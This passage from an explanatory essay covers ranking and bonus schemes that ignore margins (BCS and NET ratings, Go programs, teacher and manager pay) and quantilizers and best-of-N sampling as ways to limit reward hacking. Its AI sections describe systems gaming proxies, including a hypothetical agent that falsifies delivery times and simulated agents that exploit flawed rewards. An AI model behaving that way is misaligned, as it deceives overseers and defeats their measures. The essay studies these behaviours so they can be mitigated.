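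*The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (2026), a review of college ranking methods, similarly argues that treating narrow and dominant wins alike works better when teams play many games. Luck in close games largely evens out over an 82-game professional basketball season, but often does not over a twelve-game college football season.

The loss of accuracy hurt some teams more than others. In Associated Press' *Throw Out The Scores?*, from the 2010 season, Sagarin complained that the BCS was "throwing away information" and gave the example of Boise State, which played in a weak conference. His rating that counted margins ranked Boise State 5th and Auburn, which had won several close games against stronger opponents, 15th. His win-only rating ranked Boise State 13th and Auburn 1st. Boise State could show that it was better than its schedule suggested mainly by winning by a lot, and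 the BCS rule ignored margins.

Kenneth Massey, another BCS ranker, agreed that a comprehensive rating would use scores but defended leaving them out. In his view, the aim of sport is to win, and the BCS existed to match the teams that most deserved to play for the title. If he is right, part of the lost predictive accuracy didn't matter, because the BCS was meant to reward what teams had achieved more than to forecast their next games. Bill Hancock, the BCS's executive director, also accepted that margins carried information but said that using them would do too much harm to sportsmanship.

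### Where margins still counted

Hancock's argument depends on whether the ban led teams to run up the score less often. Bowden had expected the earlier changes to take the pressure off coaches, but his opinion doesn't show whether lopsided games became less common. A good test would compare how teams with large leads played late in games before and after 2002, since final margins also depend on how unequal the teams are.

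Removing margins from one part of an evaluation does little if the people being evaluated believe that another part still rewards them, so there is reason to expect that removing them from the computer rankings had only a modest effect. In 2002 the computers made up only 25% of the standings, and one of the other three elements was the polls, whose voters could see every score. By 2010 the computers made up a third and the polls two thirds. After Michigan State lost 37–6 and fell from 5th to 16th in one poll, its coach, Mark Dantonio, said he was sure that voters took margins into account. Oklahoma's coach, Bob Stoops, admitted trying to hold down the score at the end of a loss so that voters would not see a larger margin.

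The BCS also had trouble showing that its rankers obeyed the rule. Shortly before a playoff replaced the BCS in 2014, Sagarin introduced a win-only rating called Pure Elo, and a rating called Elo Score appeared in place of ELO_CHESS. CBS Sports noted that Elo Score, which used scores, gave results very similar to those of ELO_CHESS, and suspected that ELO_CHESS had used scores too. Sagarin denied this, saying that Elo Score was a different formula and that he had never used scores in his official BCS ratings after the ban. CBS Sports conceded that its evidence was anecdotal, and the matter was hard to settle because the formula was secret. Colley had published his method, so outsiders could check it and had found errors in his calculations.

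An unverified ban might still work for a while, because coaches respond to what they believe about the formula. A ranker who secretly used margins would get cleaner data than one who did so openly, like the evaluator in Frankel and Kartik's model who breaks a promise after people have acted on it. The advantage would end once coaches found out. The ban can last only if somebody can inspect the ratings.

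### Basketball's NET: margins return as efficiency

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, did the opposite in basketball by adding margins to its rankings. From 1981 its selection committee had sorted men's teams with the Rating Percentage Index, which ignored margins and combined a team's winning percentage with those of its opponents and their opponents. In 2018 the NCAA replaced the index with the NCAA Evaluation Tool (NET), which Sports Illustrated (2018) described as having five components: credit for beating good teams, winning percentage, an adjusted winning percentage, scoring margin, and net efficiency.

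Scoring margins beyond 10 points did not count, so that teams would not run up scores. But the rule drew attention to margins near 10. Fox Sports' *NCAA selection committee starts work with new ranking system* reported that Virginia Tech's coach, Buzz Williams, called a timeout with seconds left and his team losing by 11, partly because of the new formula. If the cap applied to losses as well as wins, one basket could have improved his team's rating even though the game was almost certainly lost.

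Net efficiency had no such cap. It is a team's points per possession minus its opponents' points per possession, where a possession is one spell with the ball. Because teams alternate possessions, both have almost the same number in a game, and so

net efficiency ≈ (points scored − points allowed) / possessions.

In a single game, net efficiency is the margin of victory divided by the number of possessions. With 70 possessions, a team that wins by 35 has a net efficiency of 0.50, and a team that wins by 10 has 0.14. Dividing by possessions removes the advantage fast-playing teams get from having the ball more often, but net efficiency still rewards scoring more points in a game that is already won.

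In 2020 the NCAA cut the NET's five components to two. As CBS Sports' *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings used to build the March Madness* explained, the NCAA dropped the capped margin and both winning percentages, kept the credit for beating good teams, and began adjusting the efficiency measure for opponent and location. With that adjustment, a strong team gets little credit for beating a weak one by the expected 30 points, but it still earns more by winning by 40.

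*How do NET rankings work in NCAA tournament selection?* (McGuire, 2025), the NCAA's explanation of the system, says that scoring margin is not a factor and calls it a misconception that teams can improve their ranking by running up the score. Scoring margin is not a named component, but the claim about running up the score is hard to reconcile with the system's use of efficiency, which rises when a team adds points. An NCAA official gave The IX Sports a better argument, that no team can run up the score in all 32 of its games. Over a 30-game season with 70 possessions a game, adding 10 needless points in one game raises a team's average by about 0.5 points per 100 possessions, which will matter only if its rivals are very close. The IX Sports reported that coaches' experience did not always fit the official account, and cited Colorado's women's team, which beat Arizona State 89–54 late in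 a season.

By March 2025 the committees were also using Wins Above Bubble, which compares a team's wins with the number a team on the edge of selection would expect against the same schedule. The men's committee consults two other measures based on results and three designed for prediction, and each member decides how to weigh them.

Men's lacrosse has debated the same trade-off more openly. The NCAA Power Index ignores goals. Because it also gives credit for the strength of opponents, a win over a very weak team can lower the winner's rating, so the index deletes such wins. *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* (2025) proposed an alternative that counts goal differences only up to seven. The limit was chosen by intuition, and the lacrosse committee could change it. *Comparing Powerwise (PWR) and the NCAA Power Index (NPI)* (2026) argues that Powerwise is often more accurate, especially for teams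 in the middle of the table, and that the index's omission of goals probably explains most of the difference. The accuracy argument relies on three examples, and neither system tries to predict results, so the paper shows more clearly how the rankings can differ than which one is right.

### Why Go programs give points away

In the board game Go, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and the size of the lead normally doesn't matter. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from games scored only as won or lost. When it was ahead, it often played moves that gave up points, which puzzled human commentators. These moves made sense because AlphaGo was designed to maximize only its chance of winning, and a simpler position with a smaller lead can be safer.

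Suppose a Go program receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A safe move wins 99% of the time, by 1 point, and an ambitious one wins 96% of the time, by 20 points. Their average rewards are 0.98 and 0.92, so the program plays the safe move. If the reward were the margin, the program would choose the ambitious move and lose four times as often. Ignoring the margin matches the goal of the game in Go, whereas in football it was meant to discourage poor sportsmanship. It also gives a player who is behind no reason to avoid a heavier defeat, so that player can take large risks.

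The drawback appears when moves have nearly the same chance of winning. If every move is almost certain to win, the program barely distinguishes a move that keeps 20 points from one that loses them. This makes it less useful to people who want to learn from its play.

KataGo, a later open-source program, uses the score in two ways, first as a prediction target. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the KataGo paper, points out that a game's result is noisy and binary but follows from finer details, the final score and who owns each point on the board. The network learns to predict these as well as the winner. If it were trained only on the result, it would have to infer which of hundreds of points mattered, whereas the ownership targets show where on the board its predictions were wrong.

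KataGo's training uses two penalties for score predictions. The first depends on how much probability the network gave to the exact final score, and the second depends on how close its probabilities were to that score. If the true margin was 6 points, a network that was sure of 7 and one that was sure of 30 would get equally large first penalties, but the second penalty would be much smaller for the network that was sure of 7. When the developers removed the ownership and score targets in a test, the program learned noticeably less efficiently.

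*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo defeated two earlier programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after training for the equivalent of only 513 days on a single graphics processor of the time. That speed came from many changes together, so it does not show how much the score targets contributed on their own. The paper also explains that some of the extra predictions, such as who owns each point, are used only to speed up training and not to choose moves.

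KataGo's second use of the score is a small bonus for a better margin, added to the reward for winning. The bonus saturates, or levels off, as the margin grows. Suppose it lies between 0 and 0.05 for wins and between −0.05 and 0 for losses. In the example above, the ambitious move could gain less than 0.05 from the bonus, but it loses 0.06 by winning less often. In general, a bonus of this size can never make the program give up more than 2.5 percentage points of its chance of winning. It acts as a tie-breaker between moves that win equally often, giving a higher reward to the one with the larger lead, much like the small cost of padding in the earlier example of the pass mark. Some developers of language models also use rewards that level off.

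### Learning from a signal without rewarding it

KataGo can learn from the full score without gaining an incentive to chase points, because training rewards accurate score predictions rather than high ones. Sagarin's two ratings were similarly separated, with PREDICTOR for forecasting games and ELO_CHESS for the BCS. The separation fails when the prediction affects the reward. NET's efficiency component may improve its forecasts, but NET also helps decide which teams reach the tournament, so teams can benefit from the points that the forecast uses.

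A ranking could separate the two by using margins to estimate how hard each opponent is to beat, and then crediting a team only for its wins. In the three-team example, this would give A a small incentive to keep its games against B close, because the more points A scores against B, the weaker B looks and the less A's wins over B are worth. The ranker can remove that incentive by leaving out A's own games when rating A's opponents.

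## Pass marks, caps and ranks in bonus pay: teachers and managers

Governments and employers also discard detail from performance measures when they reward teachers and managers. Some set pass marks or cap the bonus. Others pay by rank, which ignores the gaps between scores, just as win-only football ratings ignore the margin of victory.

### Why effort gathers near a pass mark

Suppose a school gets credit for each pupil who scores at least 60 on a test. Luck moves scores up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A teacher has time to tutor one pupil, which will raise that pupil's expected score by 5 points.

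| Pupil's expected score | Chance of passing without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 7% | 4 |
| 50 | 16% | 31% | 15 |
| 60 | 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 70 | 84% | 93% | 9 |
| 80 | 98% | 99% | 2 |

If the school earned credit for every point, tutoring any of the five pupils would earn the same amount. Under the pass mark, tutoring the pupil at 60 earns more than four times as much as tutoring the pupil at 40, although both would learn the same amount.

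In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools. The district introduced its own test-based reforms in 1996. No Child Left Behind, a federal law that judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard, followed in 2002. They compared pupils who took a test under the new rules with earlier pupils who had similar past scores and took the same test when little depended on it. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest.

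The standard was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers' attention moved with it. This fits the explanation in the table better than the alternative, that pupils in the middle respond best to extra teaching. The extra learning in the middle may have been real, in which case the pass mark did harm by directing honest effort away from pupils for whom it earned no credit.

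### Caps, floors and the timing of profits

Managers' bonus plans often combine a pass mark with a cap. *Recognition Rules and Compensation* (Bonham, 2019) describes the usual form, in which managers get no bonus below a minimum level of performance, a bonus that grows over some range, and often no further increase above a maximum. If the measure is profit, managers can partly choose the year in which it appears, because accountants record many gains and costs before or after the cash changes hands, in entries called accruals. For example, a manager may be able to write off a doubtful debt either this year or next.

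*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy 1984; journal version 1985) studied how managers use this freedom (summarised in Healthcare Economist 2007). Managers whose profits are below the minimum have a reason to "take a bath", or make a bad year look worse, because they have no bonus left to lose and the costs they record now will not reduce next year's profit. Managers well above the cap also gain by pushing profit into later years, while those between the two limits gain by bringing it forward. Healy found accruals that fitted this account.

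Under a bonus plan that pays 5% of any profit between $10 million and $20 million, a manager can sometimes gain by moving profit into the next year, even though the company earns nothing extra. If profit is $8 million this year and will be $15 million next year, the two bonuses total $250,000. Moving $2 million into next year raises the total to $350,000. If profit is $24 million this year and will be $15 million next year, moving $4 million raises the total from $750,000 to $950,000.

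Later studies of accruals gave mixed results. Holthausen and colleagues (1995) could not replicate all of Healy's findings. Gaver and colleagues (1995) found the opposite pattern, in which managers evened out their profits instead of making bad years worse.

Steenburgh describes a related pattern in sales, which Oyer (1998) found in company data from many industries: revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of a company's financial year and dip in the first quarter of the next. Salespeople close to an annual target may be hurrying customers into buying early, or salespeople may be working harder as the deadline approaches and resting afterwards. It is hard to tell which from company totals. Steenburgh followed individual salespeople at one firm and concluded that bonuses mainly made them work harder.

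In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argued that companies should remove the floors, jumps and caps and pay bonuses along a straight line, with the same reward for each extra dollar of profit whether or not the manager has met a target. Managers would then have no reason to move profit between years, or to understate what they could achieve when negotiating the target. In the example, a manager who received 5% of every dollar would earn $1.15 million in total on profits of $8 million and $15 million, however the accounts divided the $23 million between the two years. The line would have to continue below zero, with managers paying money back after a loss, because otherwise the point where the bonus reaches zero would be a new floor.

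However, a straight line rewards every other kind of gaming at every level of profit. Suppose the manager can add $2 million to reported profit by neglecting maintenance, and the costs will appear only after the manager leaves. Under the plan with limits, this adds nothing to the bonus if profit is $8 million or $24 million, and $100,000 if it is $15 million. Under the straight line, it adds $100,000 in all three cases. Jensen's advice works best where people can move results between periods but cannot inflate them. Where they can do both, the company has to decide which does more harm, or use a straight line with a lower rate, as in Holmström's model of manipulation.

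Companies have mostly kept their floors and caps, although researchers have called them counterproductive. Bonham looks for the reason in accounting rules, but the cap's effect on inflated profits may also be part of the reason.

### Paying for order alone

A school authority that wants to pay teachers for their pupils' progress has to compare scores from different tests. A score of 60 must mean the same this year as last year, and testing agencies usually ensure this by repeating some questions and formats. Teachers can then predict part of the next test and coach pupils for it. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) cites teachers in Arizona who set maths story problems only in the format used by one standard test. In two school districts, teachers stopped asking pupils to compose their own writing and had them look for mistakes in prepared passages instead.

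Barlevy and Neal propose a bonus that uses only the order of pupils' scores. The authority compares each pupil with others across the school system who began the year at the same level, in comparable classrooms. All of them take the same test at the end of the year. The authority calculates the share of this group that each pupil outscored, adds up the shares for each teacher's class, and pays the teacher a bonus in proportion to the total.

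Here is a class of three, in which each pupil has four similar pupils in other schools.

| Starting level | Pupil's final score | Scores of similar pupils elsewhere | Share beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42 | 30, 38, 40, 55 | 3/4 |
| Middle | 61 | 58, 63, 66, 70 | 1/4 |
| High | 88 | 75, 80, 84, 86 | 4/4 |

The shares add up to 2, so at $200 for a full share the teacher receives $400. If a harder test next year lowered every score by a third, the order of the scores and the bonus would stay the same. The authority can therefore use new questions and a new format each year. Teachers also gain nothing by lobbying for a more generous scale. Barlevy and Neal cite evidence that several American states raised their proficiency rates by making tests easier without adjusting the scoring.

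Using only the order of scores does not stop coaching. Suppose the test format stays the same and the teacher spends three weeks on drills that add 6 points to each score but teach nothing. The middle pupil now scores 67 and beats three of the four, so the total rises to 2.5 and the teacher earns another $100. If every teacher did this, the ranks would return to where they started and all the pupils would have lost three weeks. An unfamiliar test protects against this coaching, and a system based on order makes it possible to use one.

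The teacher's score does not depend on how far a pupil finishes ahead of or behind a rival. If the strongest pupil had reached 98 instead of 88, the teacher would have earned no more. Each rival's score acts as a small pass mark, but teachers do not know in advance where these marks will fall, and in a large comparison group they lie close together. Almost any improvement therefore has some chance of moving a pupil past a rival, so teachers have a reason to help every pupil.

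The authority also cannot measure overall progress from ranks, because if every teacher improved equally, the ranks and bonuses would not change. Barlevy and Neal suggest tracking progress with a separate test that does not affect pay. That test can safely repeat questions, because coaching students for it would not raise anyone's bonus.

#### How large the prize should be

The authority wants teachers to put in effort as long as it is worth more to pupils than it costs the teacher. Let R be the value to a pupil of one more unit of class teaching. Let h(0) be the rate at which that unit raises the pupil's chance of beating a similar pupil when both teachers are making the same effort. Barlevy and Neal show that the right prize for winning a comparison is

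prize = R / h(0).

If an extra hour is worth $3 to each pupil and raises the pupil's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, the prize should be $3/0.015 = $200. The extra hour then earns the teacher $3 per pupil on average, which is what it is worth. When each pupil has four rivals, the authority divides the prize by four and pays the teacher $50 for each rival the pupil beats.

This result holds only if luck affects scores enough. If scores followed teaching very closely, a little extra effort would win almost every comparison, and the formula would set a prize too small to justify the full effort. Teachers must also believe the contests are even. The authority can help by comparing teachers with similar experience and resources, but if teachers privately know how their ability compares with the rest, all of them put in less than the ideal effort. The scheme does nothing to prevent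 outright cheating, and it gives teachers no reason to develop qualities in students that the test doesn't measure, such as curiosity.

### Trials in China, Uganda and Tanzania

Researchers have tested pay for percentile in several randomised trials, measuring its effects in standard deviations of pupils' test scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

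*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of bonuses for sixth-grade maths teachers in rural western China. In one group of schools, teachers earned bonuses according to their pupils' percentiles among similar pupils. In a second group, bonuses depended on the class's average final score, and in a third, on its average gain over the year. All three groups competed for prizes of the same size, so the trial isolated the effect of the measure. Doubling the prizes, from a top reward of about one month's salary to about two, made no significant difference.

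In rural Uganda, teachers often encourage weak pupils to leave before the national examination, because poor results bring unwelcome attention to the school. In *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, Gilligan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2018) tested whether rewarding teachers for each pupil's performance would help. J-PAL's *Leveraging Teacher Incentives to Improve Student Performance and Reduce Dropout in Uganda* reports that the study covered 302 schools and 9,000 pupils.

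*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) reports the Tanzanian trial, which compared ranks directly with pass marks. The researchers randomly assigned 60 schools to pay for percentile, 60 to a scheme called Levels and 60 to a comparison group without bonuses. Levels set a pass mark for each skill in the early curriculum, from recognising letters to division. Each skill had a fixed budget, divided among the pupils who passed, so harder skills paid more. In the first year, a teacher earned about $0.33 for each third-grader who passed addition and $1.74 for each who passed multiplication.

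| Trial | Schools | Basis of the bonus | Effect on test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (Loyalka and colleagues) | 216 | Percentile among similar pupils | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| | | Class average | Not significant |
| | | Average gain | Not significant |
| Uganda (Gilligan and colleagues) | 302 | Percentile among similar pupils | 0.01 overall (not significant); 0.11 in schools with textbooks |
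| Tanzania (Mbiti and colleagues), second year | 180 | Percentile among similar pupils | 0.13 on the test used for bonuses; 0.04 on a separate test (not significant) |
| | | Several pass marks | 0.22 on the test used for bonuses; 0.095 on a separate test |

In Uganda, the scheme also kept more pupils in school. Gilligan and colleagues found that it raised attendance two school years later from 56% to 60%, and from 57% to 64% in schools with textbooks. Teachers reported similar increases in effort with and without books, which suggests that the extra effort had little effect without books. Mbiti and colleagues report that a further trial, run by Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2019) with Rwanda's government, improved both effort and learning.

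In Tanzania, pupils did better under pass marks (Levels) than under ranks (pay for percentile), by 0.096 on the test used for bonuses (p = 0.097) and 0.053 on the separate test (p = 0.27), but chance could explain either difference. Both schemes also increased the share of pupils who took the test used for bonuses, by 5 percentage points under Levels and 3 under pay for percentile. Once the researchers allow for this, the plausible effect of Levels on maths ranges from slightly below zero to 0.32. Still, the results show no sign of the advantage that theory predicts for ranks.

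The separate test gives some idea of how much the bonuses raised scores without raising learning. It covered very similar material but carried no stakes for teachers or pupils, and the gains on it were less than half as large as those on the paid test under both schemes. Mbiti and colleagues think teachers persuaded pupils to try harder on the paid test. Cheating is less likely, because outside staff ran that test and gave each pupil one of ten versions at random.

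### Why pass marks kept up with ranks

The Chinese and Tanzanian results conflict less than they seem to, because no teacher in the Chinese trial earned a bonus for getting a pupil past a fixed standard. The simpler Chinese schemes ranked teachers by class averages or gains, which gives an advantage to those who start with the right pupils. The trial therefore shows that a contest works better when it compares similar pupils, but it does not show whether a contest is better than pass marks.

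Having several pass marks also gave teachers less incentive to focus on pupils near a single mark. In the Tanzanian trial's second year, pupils at every starting level gained by similar amounts under Levels. Scores also did not bunch just above the pass marks, as they might have if teachers had concentrated on borderline pupils. Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) report substantial gains from a later, cheaper phase of the programme, again with no systematic difference by starting score.

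The teachers seem to have understood the rules of pay for percentile, so complexity probably doesn't explain the weaker results of ranks. The researchers explained the scheme by comparing it to a footrace between runners of similar speed. By the end, over 90% of the teachers in that group knew that a weak pupil who finished top of a weak group would earn them more than a strong pupil who finished low in a strong one. In the study by Loyalka and colleagues, teachers responded to the same scheme after about two hours of training and a quiz.

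A teacher can understand how a bonus works without knowing how to earn it. Levels gave teachers a list of skills to teach, whereas bonuses under pay for percentile depended on what unknown teachers elsewhere achieved. This may be why teachers under pay for percentile expected bonuses 18% smaller than teachers under Levels did, although the budget per pupil was the same. Both groups expected about twice what they eventually received.

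Distrust is a less convincing explanation. *Teacher and Parental Perceptions of Performance Pay in Education* (Mbiti and Schipper, 2021) found that about 96% of teachers in an earlier Tanzanian trial covering 350 schools supported performance pay in principle. In the comparison of ranks and pass marks, over 90% of teachers expected the payments to be fair.

The researchers also had trouble matching pupils. First-graders had no earlier scores, so they were grouped by their school's past results. The researchers put about a fifth of the older pupils into a group of unknown ability. Leaving out the first-graders made little difference to the findings. An education ministry would face the same difficulty every year, since pay for percentile needs records of each child's scores over time, while Levels needs only one test at the end of the year. Mbiti and colleagues conclude that Levels is more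 cost-effective.

The trial was poorly suited to measuring the main advantage of ranks over pass marks. Both groups took the same tests, in formats borrowed from assessments that had run regularly in Tanzania since 2010. Teachers under either scheme could coach for a familiar format, and the separate test used similar questions, so it would not have detected the coaching. A trial of Barlevy and Neal's main argument would change the format every year in the schools paid by rank, keep it fixed in the schools paid by pass marks, and finally test both groups in a format that neither had seen.

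## Quantilizers: choosing at random among good actions

Under the Tanzanian pass marks, teachers got no extra credit for a pupil who passed easily. The economist Herbert Simon proposed a similar general rule for making decisions in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed that people know their options well enough to find the best one. Simon doubted this and suggested that people instead set an aspiration level, search until they find an option that reaches it, and stop. He later called this satisficing.

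A person's search usually turns up ordinary options first. A powerful computer search may turn up strange ones just as early, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid them, because it counts every option above its set level as equally good. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that an AI system that satisfices might build a second system that maximizes, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a set level.

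The announcement introduced the quantilizer, a rule that Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed for choosing among good actions. It breaks ties based on what a trusted source, such as a person, would probably do.

### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action. It also needs a score U(a) for each action and a fraction q. It sorts the actions by score, keeps the highest until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. Each action it keeps therefore has probability

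Q(a) = D(a)/q,

and the rest have probability zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. When q is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the trusted source might take.

For example, a delivery company might use an AI system to choose a plan for its warehouse. The base distribution is how often human managers choose each plan, and the score is the expected improvement in recorded delivery times.

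| Plan | How often managers choose it | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrange the shelves | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Replan the routes | 9.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Falsify the delivery times | 0.1% | 20 | −50 |

A maximizer always falsifies the times. A 10% quantilizer keeps the bottom two plans in the table, which make up 10% of the managers' choices. It then picks the routes 99% of the time and falsification 1% of the time. Because it discards the ranking above the cutoff, the 12 extra points for falsifying don't make that plan more likely to be picked.

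| q | Chance of falsifying | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.1% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 20 | −50 |

The quantilizer often picks mediocre plans if q is too large, but if q is too small, most of the plans it chooses from game the score. The company cannot find the best q from the scores, because they keep rising as q falls.

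The company also needs to commit to the first plan it draws. An operator who sees that a plan scoring 20 was available may be tempted to reject one scoring 8 and draw again. Redrawing until the result comes from the upper half of the slice is the same as halving q.

### The limit on hidden harm

Let c(a) be any cost of an action that the score leaves out, with c(a) never negative. No action's probability under the quantilizer exceeds D(a)/q, so

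average cost under Q = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·c(a)/q = (average cost under D)/q.

If 1 in 10,000 base actions is disastrous, a 1% quantilizer takes a disastrous action at most 1% of the time. The risk is that high only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are disastrous, or why. But a 1% chance of disaster may still be unacceptable, and the bound is reassuring only if the base distribution is already very safe.

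*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good. A maximizer loses this protection because the rotten apple may be the one that looks best. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same point about agents that observe false rewards in some states. Choosing randomly among the high-reward states helps because, in practice, the agent often prefers the states with false rewards. It would bring no benefit if those states were scattered at random.

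A quantilizer also gets the highest average score of any rule that keeps average harm within 1/q times the base average for every possible hidden harm. Such a rule can't give any action a probability above D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's base probability, because a harm caused only by that action would then exceed the limit. To maximize the average score under these caps, a rule must give the top-scoring action its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

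How much score the designer gives up depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the averages are as follows.

| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Limit on hidden cost, relative to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 1 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1.8 | 10 |
| 1% quantilizer | 2.7 | 100 |
| 0.1% quantilizer | 3.4 | 1,000 |
| Highest of a million draws | 4.9 | 1,000,000 |

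Each tenfold cut in q improves the score by less than the last, but allows ten times as much hidden harm. This favours moderate values of q, at least when rare actions are not enormously better than common ones.

### When imitating or maximizing is safer

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Carey writes the true reward as the score U plus a hidden reward I, which can be negative, and assumes that I averages at least −k over the base distribution. This means that the people who demonstrate the task may leave a harm out of the score, but they don't often cause that harm themselves.

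If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is on average at least

(average score under Q) − k/q.

In the warehouse, falsifying the times has a hidden reward of −70 and managers do it 0.1% of the time, so k is 0.07. At q = 10%, the guarantee is 8.1 − 0.07/0.1 = 7.4. The quantilizer achieves exactly 7.4 because all the hidden harm lies in the top 10% of actions.

The best choice changes with what the designer can assume about the hidden reward.

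| Hidden reward | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but may be very negative | A quantilizer, with q chosen to suit the problem |
| Has a lower limit but may be very positive | Either maximizing or imitation |
| Has no limit in either direction | Imitation |

Large hidden benefits can conceal large harms in the base average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The base average is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer may choose only harmful actions. MIRI lists this problem among the known weaknesses of Taylor's design. It matters most for actions with far-reaching consequences, which can be very good or very bad for reasons that nobody foresees.

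Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks whose proxy rewards could be gamed. In the first, a car had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball program could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalised. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

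In all three tasks, programs trained to maximize the proxy gamed it and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. The 1% quantilizer also beat plain imitation by a wide margin in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so it did not predict that the method would work best in hopping. Scarce data may partly explain the pinball result, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is fewer than four games.

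### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N responses to a prompt, and a program returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The program can return a particular response only if the model wrote it in one of the N attempts, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. The bound on hidden harm therefore holds with N in place of 1/q.

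Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response by N·u^(N−1), where u is its position in the ranking of scores, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). With N = 100, the factor is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A 1% quantilizer multiplies the probability of every response above the 99th percentile by 100 and never chooses the rest. Best-of-100 therefore favours higher-scoring responses even within the top 1%, where gaming is most likely, yet it takes about 37% of its choices from below that group. Its average choice is at the 99th percentile, compared with 99.5 for the quantilizer, although both have the same limit on hidden cost.

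A developer can also build a quantilizer directly by sampling 1,000 responses and returning one of the ten best at random. This keeps the hundredfold limit but needs ten times as many samples as best-of-100. Sampling becomes impractical when q is extremely small. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer would avoid the repeated sampling, but how to do so is an open problem, according to a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

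### Choosing how hard to select

The simplest protection against gaming is to keep N small in best-of-N sampling. Suppose a response's true quality equals its position in the ranking up to the 95th percentile, and every response above that is worthless gaming. Best-of-4 then achieves an average quality of 0.62, the highest best-of-N can reach, while best-of-50 achieves only 0.07. A 31% quantilizer does better, at 0.69, but a 5% quantilizer gets zero because every response it chooses from is gaming. A rule that skipped the top 5% would do better still, but an evaluator could use it only if they knew where the gaming began.

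Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward from best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. So if selection helps at first and later does harm, there is a single best N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. The evaluator must still measure true quality for that sample, perhaps with a better but more expensive judge.

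They also use HedgeTune to tune soft best-of-N, a softer rule that samples N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Lowering λ shrinks the differences between scores before the draw. In one test, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for only the top 5%. Once N reached about 50, well-tuned soft selection got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. When the proxy was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which doesn't use the scores at all.

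Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good alternative policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/N + √N·ε,

where C measures how rarely the base model writes responses as good as the alternative's, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's responses. The first part falls with N because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because selection can make the responses with the largest errors up to N times likelier. The average squared error can then rise from ε² to N·ε², and its square root is √N·ε. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 0.09 at N = 34 and 0.32 at N = 1,000.

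Huang and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this decline. It gives each response a probability proportional to

D(a) × max(0, score − λ),

so it drops everything below a cutoff λ, as a quantilizer does, but still gives some extra weight to higher scores. A separate setting controls how strongly it selects, so taking more samples does not make the selection more extreme. The researchers tested it on school maths problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The figures show the percentage change in accuracy compared with using the language model alone.

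| Reward model (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | Huang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

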